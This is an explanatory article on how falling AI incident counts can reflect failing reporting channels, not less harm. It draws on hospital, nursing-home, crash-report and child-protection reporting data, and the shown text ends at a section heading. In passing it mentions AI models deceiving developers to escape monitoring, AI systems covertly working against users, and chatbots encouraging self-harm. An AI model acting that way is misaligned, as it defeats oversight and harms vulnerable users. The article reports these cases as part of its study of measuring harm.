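# Falling AI incident reports: telling less harm from a broken reporting channel

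## Why can the same fall in reports mean less harm or less reporting?

Organisations that run AI systems learn about much of the harm those systems cause from reports. A customer complains, a program flags an output, or a company files an incident report with a regulator, and somebody counts the reports each month. A falling count can mean that the system harms fewer people, or that it harms as many people as before but fewer of those cases are counted. Hospitals and disease-control programmes face the same ambiguity, which statisticians call the benchmark problem. Without an independent measure of what happened, nobody can separate how often events occur from how often people record them.

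In a hypothetical case, a company's customer service AI assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a month. One month, 100 customers complain that the assistant harmed them, for instance with a wrong answer about a refund that cost them money. The next month, 60 complain, with the number of conversations unchanged. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since a count of about 100 independent complaints usually differs from its average by about 10. The managers now want to offer the assistant to more customers and move half of the complaint reviewers to other work. That is sensible if the assistant has improved, but if the complaint form has broken, they would be expanding a system that does as much harm as before and leaving fewer people to review complaints.

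### Who or what produces a report

The company in the invented case is a *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it built the model. Its 100 reports are all *complaints*, which come from the people affected.

A *flagged output* is one that software or staff reviewing conversations have picked out as a possible problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of such software. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) screen conversations as they happen, slower ones recheck whatever the fast ones flagged, and others periodically scan stored logs. People then sort the real problems from the false alarms.

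Automated flags cannot replace complaints. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that humans, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents it examined, and automated monitors reported the rest. A deployer that counted only automated alerts would have missed more than a third of these incidents, although they were faults in cloud services, a wider category than harm to a user.

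An *incident report* is a formal record that an organisation sends to an authority, or that anyone submits to a public collection. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system (usually the company that developed it) must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Few such reports exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the high-risk rules as starting in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

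Definitions of an incident also vary. The OECD's definition requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that California's law on frontier models also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

### The formula

For any of these kinds of report, the expected number in a month is a product:

**reports = exposure × harm rate × capture rate**

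*Exposure* is how much people use the system, here 1,000,000 conversations. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per conversation. The *capture rate* is the share of harmful events that end up in the count. A capture rate below one is *underreporting*, whatever the cause. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) start from the same three factors in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and argue that raw counts of AI incidents mix them together.

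Between a harmful event and its place in the count stands the *reporting channel*: people, forms, software, reviewers and rules. An event can drop out of it at four stages, and each stage passes on some share of what survived the one before:

**capture rate = noticed × reported × received × counted**

Many harms go unreported because the people affected don't notice them. A customer who believes a wrong answer about a refund deadline doesn't know there is anything to complain about. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searched posts on X for AI systems covertly working against their users' wishes, says less technical users are likely to overlook such behaviour. People may also notice a harm but not report it. The study gives the example of professional developers, who may recognise the behaviour but be unable to share the transcript because of confidentiality.

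After someone sends a report, it must still arrive, and a broken web form can stop it. The last stage, counting, is easy to overlook. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news stories. Those incidents had 4,743 news reports attached, so the total depends on whether incidents or reports are counted. It also depends on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If a deployer changes such a rule, its total can change even when the assistant behaves as before.

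In the invented case, suppose 2 in every 1,000 conversations do some harm, which makes 2,000 harmful events a month. Customers notice half of them and report a fifth of those they notice. Every report arrives, and reviewers accept half, rejecting the others as too vague or too minor. The capture rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 5%, and 5% of 2,000 is the 100 complaints of the first month. The table follows the events through the channel for that month and for four different ways the count could fall to 60.

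| Invented scenario | Harmful events | Noticed | Reported | Received | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Harm rate falls to 1.2 per 1,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Share received falls to 0.6 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Harm rate falls to 1.5 per 1,000, share received to 0.8 | 1,500 | 750 | 150 | 120 | 60 |
| Harm rate rises to 3 per 1,000, share received falls to 0.4 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 120 | 60 |

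If the harm rate fell to 1.2, the assistant became 40% safer. If the form instead began to lose two in five complaints, harm did not fall, and managers who trust the reports would underestimate it by 800 events a month. The harm rate and the share of complaints the form records may also both have changed, in the same direction or in opposite ones. Even an assistant that became 50% more harmful could produce 60 recorded complaints if the form lost enough of the rest.

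### Why more of the same data does not help

You can't tell less harm from less reporting using monthly totals alone, even with a longer series or a better model. Suppose that harmful events happen at random at some average rate, and that each has the same independent chance of being counted (the capture rate). The monthly totals then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent events. Its only parameter is the average number of events multiplied by the capture rate. An average of 1,200 events a month at a 5% capture rate and an average of 2,000 at 3% both give a mean of 60 and the same scatter around it.

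Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove a similar result in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, which studies residents' reports to a city about problems such as fallen trees. An analyst who discards duplicate reports cannot separate how often trees fall from how readily people report them. They therefore keep the duplicates. The first report establishes that a tree is down, and later reports show how quickly people in that neighbourhood report a fallen tree. This method is hard to apply to conversations with a customer-service assistant, which usually have only one witness and so are unlikely to produce duplicate reports.

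Other information about the cases can help, but only when combined with assumptions. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) includes a study of injuries from interpersonal violence in which every variable that affected the reporting rate also affected the true rate. The model could separate the two rates only with constraints from outside knowledge. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) derives true rates of harm from individual reports only if the analyst estimates or assumes how people report. It also raises the problem of false reports, which the formula above leaves out. If some of the 100 complaints were mistaken, part of the fall could come from fewer mistaken complaints. The invented case treats every counted complaint as genuine.

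There is a decent argument for watching the count anyway. Comparing the second month with the first gives

**reports₂ / reports₁ = (exposure₂ / exposure₁) × (harm rate₂ / harm rate₁) × (capture rate₂ / capture rate₁)**

If the capture rate stays the same, however low it is, its ratio is one and it drops out of the calculation. A channel that always catches 5% of harms would show a 40% fall in harm as a 40% fall in complaints. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers for this reason, on the condition that the way of measuring stays fixed. The reasoning is sound, but the managers in the invented case have no evidence that their capture rate is steady.

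### A zero and a blank

The ambiguity is worst when the count reaches zero. A recorded zero means that somebody looked, or the channel was open, and no case turned up, whereas missing data means that nobody looked or that what they found never arrived. Readers can't tell the two apart if a dashboard shows 0 both on a day without complaints and on a day when the form was offline.

Health records often don't show whether a blank means no cases or no report. Elmi (2026), in *From test result to surveillance record*, lists what a blank in a malaria report might mean: no case occurred, the clinic did not offer the service, nobody counted, or the clinic failed to report. Reading every blank as a zero makes the disease look rarer than it is. *Maternal and child health data quality in health care facilities* found that reporting software in Ghana showed data as missing both when a clinic had no births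 in a month and when it had left its births out of the report.

Two Indonesian clinics each reported no malaria over three years, but this was much stronger evidence of low infection at one than at the other. *Freedom from infection* (Nelli, Surendra and colleagues, 2024) modelled records from 46 health facilities over that period as a chain much like the one above, from infection through seeking care and getting a test to a confirmed case. One of the two clinics tested large numbers of people every month, and the model put its probability of being practically free of malaria close to 1. The other saw an average of 337 patients with fever a month but tested only one or two of them, and the model's estimates for its area ranged from 0 to 150 infections per 10,000 people.

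CDC's *Chapter 18*, part of the US public health agency's manual on disease surveillance, discusses how to tell "if zero means zero." The campaign against polio in the Americas required clinics to report every week, even when they had seen no case of acute flaccid paralysis, the sudden limb weakness that polio can cause. Spanish hospitals send similar reports each month, according to *Acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance*, and the share of forms that arrive is itself used as a measure of quality. A form marked "none" distinguishes a clinic that is reporting from one that isn't, but it doesn't prove that anyone looked for cases. CDC cites an evaluation in one country where local staff sent in negative reports without looking.

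The Indonesian records are also relevant to the managers' plan to move reviewers elsewhere. Magelang district gained malaria-free status in 2014. Nelli and colleagues report that funding for prevention then fell, clinics tested less, and within a year the district had a significant outbreak. Looking less because the count is low lowers the count further, and that drop can be mistaken for further success.

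### When the count rises, or stays flat

By the same formula, reports can rise while harm falls. Suppose the company in the invented case puts a complaint button in every chat window, so that customers report two fifths of the harm they notice instead of one fifth. Suppose it also improves the assistant, and the harm rate drops from 2 to 1.5 per 1,000. Complaints then rise from 100 to 150, while harmful events fall from 2,000 to 1,500.

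The data notes in NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* say that recorded safety events have increased year on year, and that this probably reflects a better recording culture. The previous year's notes, in NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January, February, March 2025)* (2025), warn against comparing hospital trusts by their recording rates, since a low rate may be a sign of under-recording and a high one of openness. That warning seems right, but the explanation for the rise remains a judgement, because a growing count cannot prove either better recording or worse care.

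Growth in use can raise the number of incidents even as the rate of harm per conversation falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users sought support. Such responses rose 1.7-fold, from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought such support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, and anyone who saw only those entries would have inferred that the problem had grown sixfold. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's published figures to other companies' products, and the paper's model assigns a 58.6% probability to the explanation that harm per conversation fell as use grew.

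Growth can also hide a failing channel. Suppose use of the invented assistant doubles to 2,000,000 conversations at the original harm rate of 2 per 1,000, while the capture rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. The monthly count stays at 100, but the number of harmful events missing from it rises from 1,900 to 3,900. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) conjectures that underreporting may be growing in a similar way in public incident data. Growing attention to AI brings in more reports, but each failure gets less coverage as the systems become routine, and the paper's guess is that the second effect is larger.

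In the invented case, dividing complaints by use would reveal the change, because complaints per million conversations drop from 100 to 50. That drop could still mean either that the assistant does half as much harm per conversation or that the channel catches half as large a share of the harm.

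## How much harm goes unreported where someone has checked?

To measure a capture rate, an auditor has to find harmful events without relying on reports, then check whether each one appears in the reporting system. Hospitals are a good place to do this because staff record every patient's treatment whether or not anyone reports a problem, and auditors can read those records years later.

### At least half of the harm in American hospitals

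The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice checked how much patient harm hospitals fail to record. For the more recent audit, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), reviewers read the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were covered by Medicare, the public insurance mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. The reviewers found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems held those events. They received answers for 266 events, and hospitals had failed to capture about half of those.

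The hospitals may have missed more than half of the events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the events were absent from the hospitals' systems, and the auditors could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. The hospitals had definitely captured the other 94 events, or 35%, so the share they missed is between 49% and 65%. The hospitals answered in 2023, five years after the events, and some may have lost track of records they once had.

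Staff missed most of these events because they did not recognize them as harm or did not normally record them, rather than because they were hiding them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists the reasons staff gave. Staff had not thought of 46% of the missed events as harm, usually because the event was a known complication or side effect. Another 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's illness. For 16% (Fierce Healthcare reports 18%), recording such events was not standard practice, and several hospitals collected only those that led to serious injury or death. Staff conceded that they should have captured 8%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than temporary ones.

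The auditors may have been too strict, but that can't explain the whole gap. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects, with some justification, that they counted ordinary side effects of good care, such as lethargy in a patient who took opioids for a broken ankle. Even if we exclude the roughly 60 missed events that staff did not regard as harm, hospitals still missed about 70 of the remaining 206, or a third.

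Hospitals often did not investigate or report the harm events they captured. The auditors had enough information to follow up on 48 of these events, and hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the authorities, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025; CMS is the agency that runs Medicare). Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to a state had contributed to a patient's death. Some events went unreported because of confusion about the rules. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission.

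Hospitals also voluntarily reported seven of the other captured events. So they reported at most 12 of the 266 events, under 5%, to anyone outside the hospital, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations, which the auditors could not see. Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act will depend on similar steps, because a provider must first learn of an incident and then decide that the rules cover it.

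### Did hospitals improve from 86% missed to 49%?

The earlier audit, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), traced 293 harm events among patients who left hospital in October 2008 and found 40 of them (14%) in the hospitals' incident reporting systems. All 189 hospitals had such a system. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

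The 86% and 49% figures don't measure the same thing, although HHS OIG writes that the drop "suggests improvement." In 2012 the auditors looked for each event in incident reporting systems, which rely mostly on staff filing reports. In 2025 they also accepted other kinds of surveillance, and hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). The size of the drop also depends on how doubtful cases are treated. The share of events that hospitals had definitely captured rose from 14% to 35%, a smaller change than the drop from 86% to 49%.

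Hospitals probably know about more of the harm to their patients than they did in 2008, but there is much less reason to think that nurses and doctors report more of it. These audits also can't show whether care became safer. Reviewers found harm in 27% of patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018, but HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025) warns against comparing the two figures directly because the method and the Medicare population had changed.

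### Reading the records

All of these comparisons depend on the quality of the record review. The usual method is a *trigger tool*, a list of clues that suggest something went wrong, such as a pressure ulcer or a return to hospital within 30 days. Nurses search each record for the clues, then physicians read the suspicious records and decide whether care harmed the patient. The method doesn't depend on anyone reporting harm, but it can find only harm that left evidence in the notes.

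Trigger tools are also imprecise. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) pooled 54 studies with 194,470 hospital admissions and found an average of 30 harmful events per 100 admissions. The studies differed so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5 to 165. Reviewers agree reasonably well, though far from perfectly, with studies typically ranging from 0.34 to 0.89 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. This imprecision is less of a problem for estimating a capture rate, because the auditor only needs a fair set of real events to look up. A bias towards events that are easy to see in the notes would still distort the result.

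Two European studies used record review to test reporting systems, and both found that a far smaller share of harmful events had been reported than in the American audits. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) took 498 harmful events from 2004 that reviewers had found in 5,375 patient records at 14 Dutch hospitals. They looked for each event in informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims and incident reports by staff, and found 18 of them, or 3.6%. Staff had reported ten and patients or their relatives nine, including one event reported by both.

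The true reporting rate may be somewhat higher, because patients could have complained after the study's cut-off at the end of 2004, and doctors at some hospitals discussed complications in meetings that left no formal record. But even if the study missed as many reports as it found, more than nine in ten events would have gone unreported. The result also doesn't describe hospital patients in general, because the study deliberately drew nearly half of its records from patients who had died.

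The hospitals' four systems held 9,432 usable reports for that year, but most of those that concerned patients in the sample were about something other than the harm the reviewers had found. The same problem is clearer in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014), a study of one Swedish hospital. A team reviewed 20 random records a month from 2009 to 2012 and found 271 harmful events in 960 records. Of these, 17, or 6.3%, were in the hospital's voluntary reporting system. Scaled up to all 128,100 comparable admissions, the findings imply about 36,000 harmful events over the four years. The reporting system received 24,834 reports of harm, incidents and near misses in that time, so anyone who compared only the totals might have thought that it caught two thirds of the harm.

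Rutberg and colleagues had a measure of harm that did not depend on reports, which most organisations lack. The same small team took it every month. It showed no significant change over the four years, despite campaigns on infections, early warning signs and staff communication. However, the sample contained only about 50 harmed patients a year, so harm would have had to change by roughly a third from one year to the next to be distinguishable from chance.

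A change in the capture rate is also hard to detect with a small audit. In the invented case, a fall in the capture rate from 5% to 3% would explain the whole drop from 100 complaints to 60. Suppose the company found 500 harmful conversations in each month, about as many events as the Dutch study had, and checked how many had led to complaints. It would expect to find 25 in the first month and 15 in the second. But if the capture rate had not changed, a gap of ten or more would still occur by chance about one time in ten. An audit of that size can show that most harm goes unreported, but it is a weak test of whether reporting got worse between the two months.

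### Falls that nobody could mistake

When a nursing home resident falls, breaks a bone and goes to hospital, the harm is clear. American nursing homes must record such falls in assessments they send to the government. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared those assessments with hospitals' Medicare bills. The bills showed 42,236 serious falls among residents between July 2022 and June 2023, and the homes had left out 18,369 of them.

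The government publishes each home's fall rate on a website for families choosing one. Homes with the lowest published rates, 2% or less, had omitted almost two thirds of the falls recorded in the hospital bills, while homes with the highest, 5% or more, had omitted about a third. One home in New York had reported 3 of its 13 serious falls, which gave it a published rate of 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%. It had the top rating of five stars.

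Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since leaving out a fall lowers the published rate. If two homes have the same number of falls, but one reports a third of them and the other two thirds, the home that reports less will look twice as safe. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found the same pattern among agencies that care for people at home. These agencies left out 55% of serious falls, and the ones with the lowest published fall rates reported falls least often.

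| Where auditors checked | Harmful events they traced | Share in the reporting system |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2008 | 293 | 14% |
| US hospitals, 2018 | 266 | 35%, with another 16% unclear |
| 14 Dutch hospitals, 2004 | 498 | 3.6% |
| One Swedish hospital, 2009–2012 | 271 | 6.3% |
| US nursing homes, serious falls, 2022–2023 | 42,236 | 57% |

The capture rate is highest, at barely more than half, for the event that is easiest to recognise and that homes are legally required to record. The other rows can't be used to rank the countries, because the auditors counted different things as harm and searched different systems. But they do show that we can't assume a working reporting system records most of what goes wrong.

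### Why people stay silent

The best-supported explanation for unreported harm is that people don't see the event as something to report. In the 2012 audit, hospital administrators thought staff had seen 62% of all the harm events this way. Staff tended to report only mistakes, leaving out injuries that involved no obvious error or that they saw every week. They had reported only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, a common source of harm. These explanations are second-hand, since HHS OIG asked administrators, two years later, why other people had not reported. Still, hospitals gave much the same answer in the later audit.

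Harm can also go unreported because reporting takes effort or people are unsure how to do it. For another 25% of the events in 2012, administrators said that staff commonly reported harm of that type but had not done so this time. They suspected that staff lacked time or believed a colleague would report it. In interviews for *Exploring multidimensional determinants of medication error reporting in China*, one physician was unsure how to report a medication error and said the hospital had no dedicated system for them. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues suggest that patients, too, may not know how to complain or may not want to spend the time.

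People may also decide that reporting is futile. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), Mark Graban, who writes about hospital management, suggests that staff in the 2025 audit had learned that little happens after a report, rather than being afraid to make one. This is plausible because hospitals investigated so few of the events they captured, but the audit doesn't show that staff stopped reporting for this reason.

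Nursing homes may leave out falls because reported falls lower their published scores and will in future affect their payments. For-profit homes omitted 45% of falls and government-owned ones 33%, which fits a financial motive. But five-star homes omitted about the same share as one-star homes (45% and 43%), which fits it less well. Homes also omitted 54% of falls among residents who stayed 100 days or less, against 27% among long-term residents, so careless paperwork for people who soon move on may matter more than money. HHS OIG did not investigate why homes failed to report. In the 2012 hospital audit, staff had reported every patient fall in the sample to an internal system that did not feed a public score, which suggests that public scoring may discourage reporting.

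The hospitals didn't mention fear among the reasons they gave the auditors, but this isn't strong evidence that fear played no part. A hospital is unlikely to volunteer to a federal inspector that its nurses are scared of their manager.

### Do better teams report more?

The classic evidence on how fear affects reporting comes from Edmondson (1996), *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She studied drug errors in eight hospital units and expected to find fewer where nurses rated their manager and team highly, but she found more. She argued that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where mistakes have serious consequences.

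CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) describes a tenfold gap in reported errors between the units. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse from one of the punitive units recalls being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" after a mistake. In the more open units, managers talked about their own mistakes.

This study is too weak to establish that a high reporting rate is a sign of safety, though people often cite it for that claim. It covered only eight units, and Edmondson had no count of errors independent of what nurses were willing to reveal. Her explanation fits the data well, but the same pattern would appear if the hospital gave its best managers the sickest patients, who need more drugs and so are exposed to more chances for error.

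*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) used an independent count of injuries, which Edmondson lacked. It compared the injuries that 38 construction contractors had logged for the US workplace safety regulator with medical claims from the same building project. Firms where workers described a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, and firms where workers described a good one had still left out 47%. This supports Edmondson's mechanism, since firms with a better climate recorded a larger share of their injuries.

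Another hospital study, summarised in *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, measured "safety organizing", meaning habits such as watching for what could go wrong and talking mistakes through. Units with more of it reported fewer medication errors over the following months. Greater trust in the manager was associated with more reports only in units where these habits were weak. Perhaps careful teams make fewer errors, and trust mainly affects reporting where care is poor, but a study that counts only reported errors can't confirm this. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell and colleagues, 2015) found no association between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates.

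Together, these studies give much more reason to distrust a low count than to be reassured by a high one. NHS England reads high reporting rates as a sign of openness, but scoring hospitals as safer when they report more would be a mistake, because a hospital could then improve its score by harming more patients.

### Does reporting fade as a product ages?

The managers in the invented case might explain their falling complaints more innocently, by saying that the assistant is no longer new. Drug safety researchers call this idea the *Weber effect*. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how reports of side effects from anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. Such a decline need not mean that the drug has become safer, because doctors may be alert to anything odd about a new drug and stop reporting a side effect once everybody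 knows about it.

Later data don't support the pattern as a general rule. Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, examined 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow Weber's curve. The number of reports about a drug also depends on how many people take it, on publicity, and on how easy it is to report. Interest in reporting problems with a new AI product could well fade too, but a deployer would need evidence from its own users to conclude that it has, and can't use a standard curve to correct for it.

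### What carries over to AI users

The hospital percentages don't transfer directly to AI, because a wrong answer about a refund is a different kind of event from an infected wound, and capture rates vary widely even between hospitals. The reasons people don't report harm transfer better, but AI reporting is at a disadvantage because hospitals have professional witnesses. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports that HHS OIG found in 2012, and a nurse can often see that something has gone wrong when the patient cannot. A customer talking to an AI customer-service assistant is usually the only person present.

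The closest comparison is therefore with what patients report themselves. In the Dutch study, patients and relatives had complained or made a claim about 9 of the 498 harmful events (1.8%). Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues also cite a New Zealand study in which 0.4% of harmful events led to a complaint. The 5% capture rate in the invented case looks fairly optimistic next to these figures.

Patients may not know that their treatment harmed them, because an injury from care can be hard to tell apart from the illness that brought them to hospital. Similarly, a customer who believes an AI's wrong answer about a refund deadline may not know that they were harmed, or even that an AI answered. If they do complain, they may say that the company's refund rules are too strict, and a reviewer looking for faults in the assistant may file the complaint under something else.

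Complaints can therefore fall because customers notice fewer errors, even if the reporting form works and staff are not afraid to report. Suppose the company in the invented case updates its assistant to write more fluently and sound more certain, but the assistant makes as many harmful errors as before. There are still 2,000 harmful events a month, but customers now notice 30% of them instead of half. They report a fifth of the 600 they notice, as before, and reviewers accept half of those 120 reports. The count falls from 100 to 60. Every part of the channel that the company controls works as it did, and a customer survey would also miss the errors that customers did not notice.

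## What makes a reporting channel fail or fall silent?

Confusion, effort and fear help explain why most harm goes unreported, but they usually change slowly. If a count falls by 40% in a month, it makes more sense to look for something that changed that month, such as software, a counting rule, a law, a form or the AI system itself.

### Crashes that reached the regulator months late

Carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible. Reports to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), were generally due within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. In August 2025, NHTSA disclosed that Tesla had filed some reports several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal, the agency attributed the delays to a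 problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

NHTSA opened an audit. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 25 September, lists 123 reports that the agency considered late. Ten of them have reference numbers between 10012 and 10023, and the list has several other tight clusters. That would fit a company that found a backlog and filed it in batches, although the numbers alone don't prove it.

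NHTSA's questions suggest that a crash report could fail at several points. A car has to transmit data about the crash, Tesla's databases have to receive the data, and automated searches have to find the crash before an employee can report it. NHTSA had preliminary information that some cars' communication modules were not working as designed. It asked for a list of every outage since August 2021 that might have affected data transmission from cars or the software that searches the data.

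In a second letter, sent on 10 October, NHTSA added that Tesla had realised some of its data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and had begun to review "older data." NHTSA asked whether that review was complete and whether Tesla knew of any other source that might still be missing crashes. It also asked how Tesla finds out that its reporting software has stopped working. Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to reply.

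Tesla seems to have learned of some of the crashes it reported late almost by chance. It has to state how it learned of each crash, and its entries include "Employee Verbal Notification", "Data Privacy Request" and "NTSB", the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A company that learns of a crash because an employee mentioned it may well have missed others.

Customers' claims would be a better way to look for unreported crashes. In September NHTSA asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it knew of from complaints or warranty claims and had not reported. The October letter omits that request and instead asks how Tesla handles complaints that its own data do not corroborate. The answer may be informative, but it can't give NHTSA a count of missing reports, as the list would have.

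The deadline has a weakness too, because it runs from when the company learns of a crash. If a fault stops the data from arriving, the company doesn't know about the crash and the deadline doesn't start. The 15-day limit in the EU AI Act works the same way, so a provider with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still report very little.

Late reports, unlike lost ones, lower one month's count and raise another's. In the invented case, suppose a fault holds back 40 of the second month's 100 complaints and releases them in the fourth month. Counted by date of arrival, the monthly totals are 100, 60, 100 and 140. Managers would see an improvement followed by a crisis, although nothing happened to the assistant in either month. Once the late complaints arrive, counting by the date of the conversation gives 100 for every month. But the managers have to decide in the second month, when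 the 40 complaints are still missing and counting by conversation date can't correct the total.

### A rule that stops counting some crashes

While Tesla's late reports were coming in, NHTSA loosened some of its reporting requirements, as Claims Journal notes. The main change for driver-assistance systems, in force since June 2025, is that a crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away. Carmakers must report it only if it has another qualifying feature, such as a death, an injury that needed hospital treatment or an inflated airbag. For vehicles that drive without a human driver, towing still triggers a report.

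This change can only lower the number of driver-assistance reports, and it does not affect how safely the cars drive. The size of the drop depends on how many earlier reports were filed only because a vehicle was towed. An analyst can calculate this because the public data record towing, airbags and injuries separately. Applying the new rule to the old reports gives a series that counts the same kinds of crashes before and after June 2025. A chart of the raw totals would make the rule change look like a safety improvement.

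The same recount is possible in the invented case. Suppose that from the second month reviewers accept only complaints about losses above $10, and that 40 of the first month's 100 complaints were about smaller sums. Under the new rule the first month also has 60 complaints, so the fall disappears. The company can only do this recount if it kept the details of the old complaints. Recounting also gets harder with time, because customers who learn that the company ignores small losses may stop reporting them, leaving none to recount.

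### Child-protection reports: 15.7 million fewer in a year

Several causes can change the number of reports at once, and the best-documented example comes from outside AI. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline. About 99% of the reports come from online platforms, which must report suspected exploitation if they become aware of it but don't have to look for it. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, a drop of 43%.

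More than half of that drop came from a new way of counting. In *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer told a congressional subcommittee that since 2024 large platforms have been able to "bundle" related reports. If thousands of users share the same illegal meme, the platform can now send a small set of reports that lists all of those users and incidents. Only Meta, historically the largest reporter, had used the feature, starting in March 2024. When NCMEC unpacked the bundles, it found 29.2 million incidents. The fall therefore splits in two:

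**36.2 million − 8.7 million (bundling) − 7.0 million (fewer incidents reported) = 20.5 million**

The fall is 19% when bundled incidents in 2024 are counted separately. This figure is still approximate because it compares incidents in 2024 with reports in 2023, which assumes that each 2023 report described one incident.

After adjusting for bundling, NCMEC found that Facebook had reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents than the year before, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining 7.0 million. Meta had also stopped sending a handful of images that broke its own rules but didn't meet the legal definition, which accounts for at most 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss, a cloud storage company, each reported at least 20% less than in 2023, and Souras could not explain why. Because Facebook's drop alone nearly equals the remaining decline, other platforms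 must have reported more, or the estimates must overlap.

NCMEC's most probable explanation for the drop in Facebook's reports is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Meta began making it the default in Facebook Messenger in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. Its software could then no longer scan those messages for known images. Users can still report a message they receive, but people who trade such images have no reason to report each other.

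The explanation is a good one, because the drop is concentrated at the company that changed its product and came in the year of the change. But NCMEC goes further when it concludes that the decrease "does not mean fewer crimes are occurring." It has no measure of the crimes apart from the reports, and it has long warned that encryption would reduce reports. Its numbers support the conclusion that Facebook stopped detecting a great deal of abuse, but they don't show whether the abuse itself rose, fell or stayed level. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if millions of offences had ceased just as the company stopped being able to see them.

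The figures vary more by country than a single global cause would suggest. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* reports that referrals about abuse images fell by about 24% from the first half of the year to the second. Among the 199 countries and territories with enough referrals to compare, 91 had a decrease and 88 an increase. Referrals fell by 54% for the Philippines and rose by 72% for Ukraine. Differences in Messenger use could explain part of this variation, since the app's encryption affects referrals most where many people use it, but NCMEC does not explain the changes in individual countries.

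A company that runs an AI assistant could also lose sight of harmful outputs if it stopped storing conversations to protect its customers' privacy. The programs that scan stored conversations would have nothing left to flag, so the number of flagged outputs would fall on the day the policy took effect.

### Counts that rise because somebody started looking

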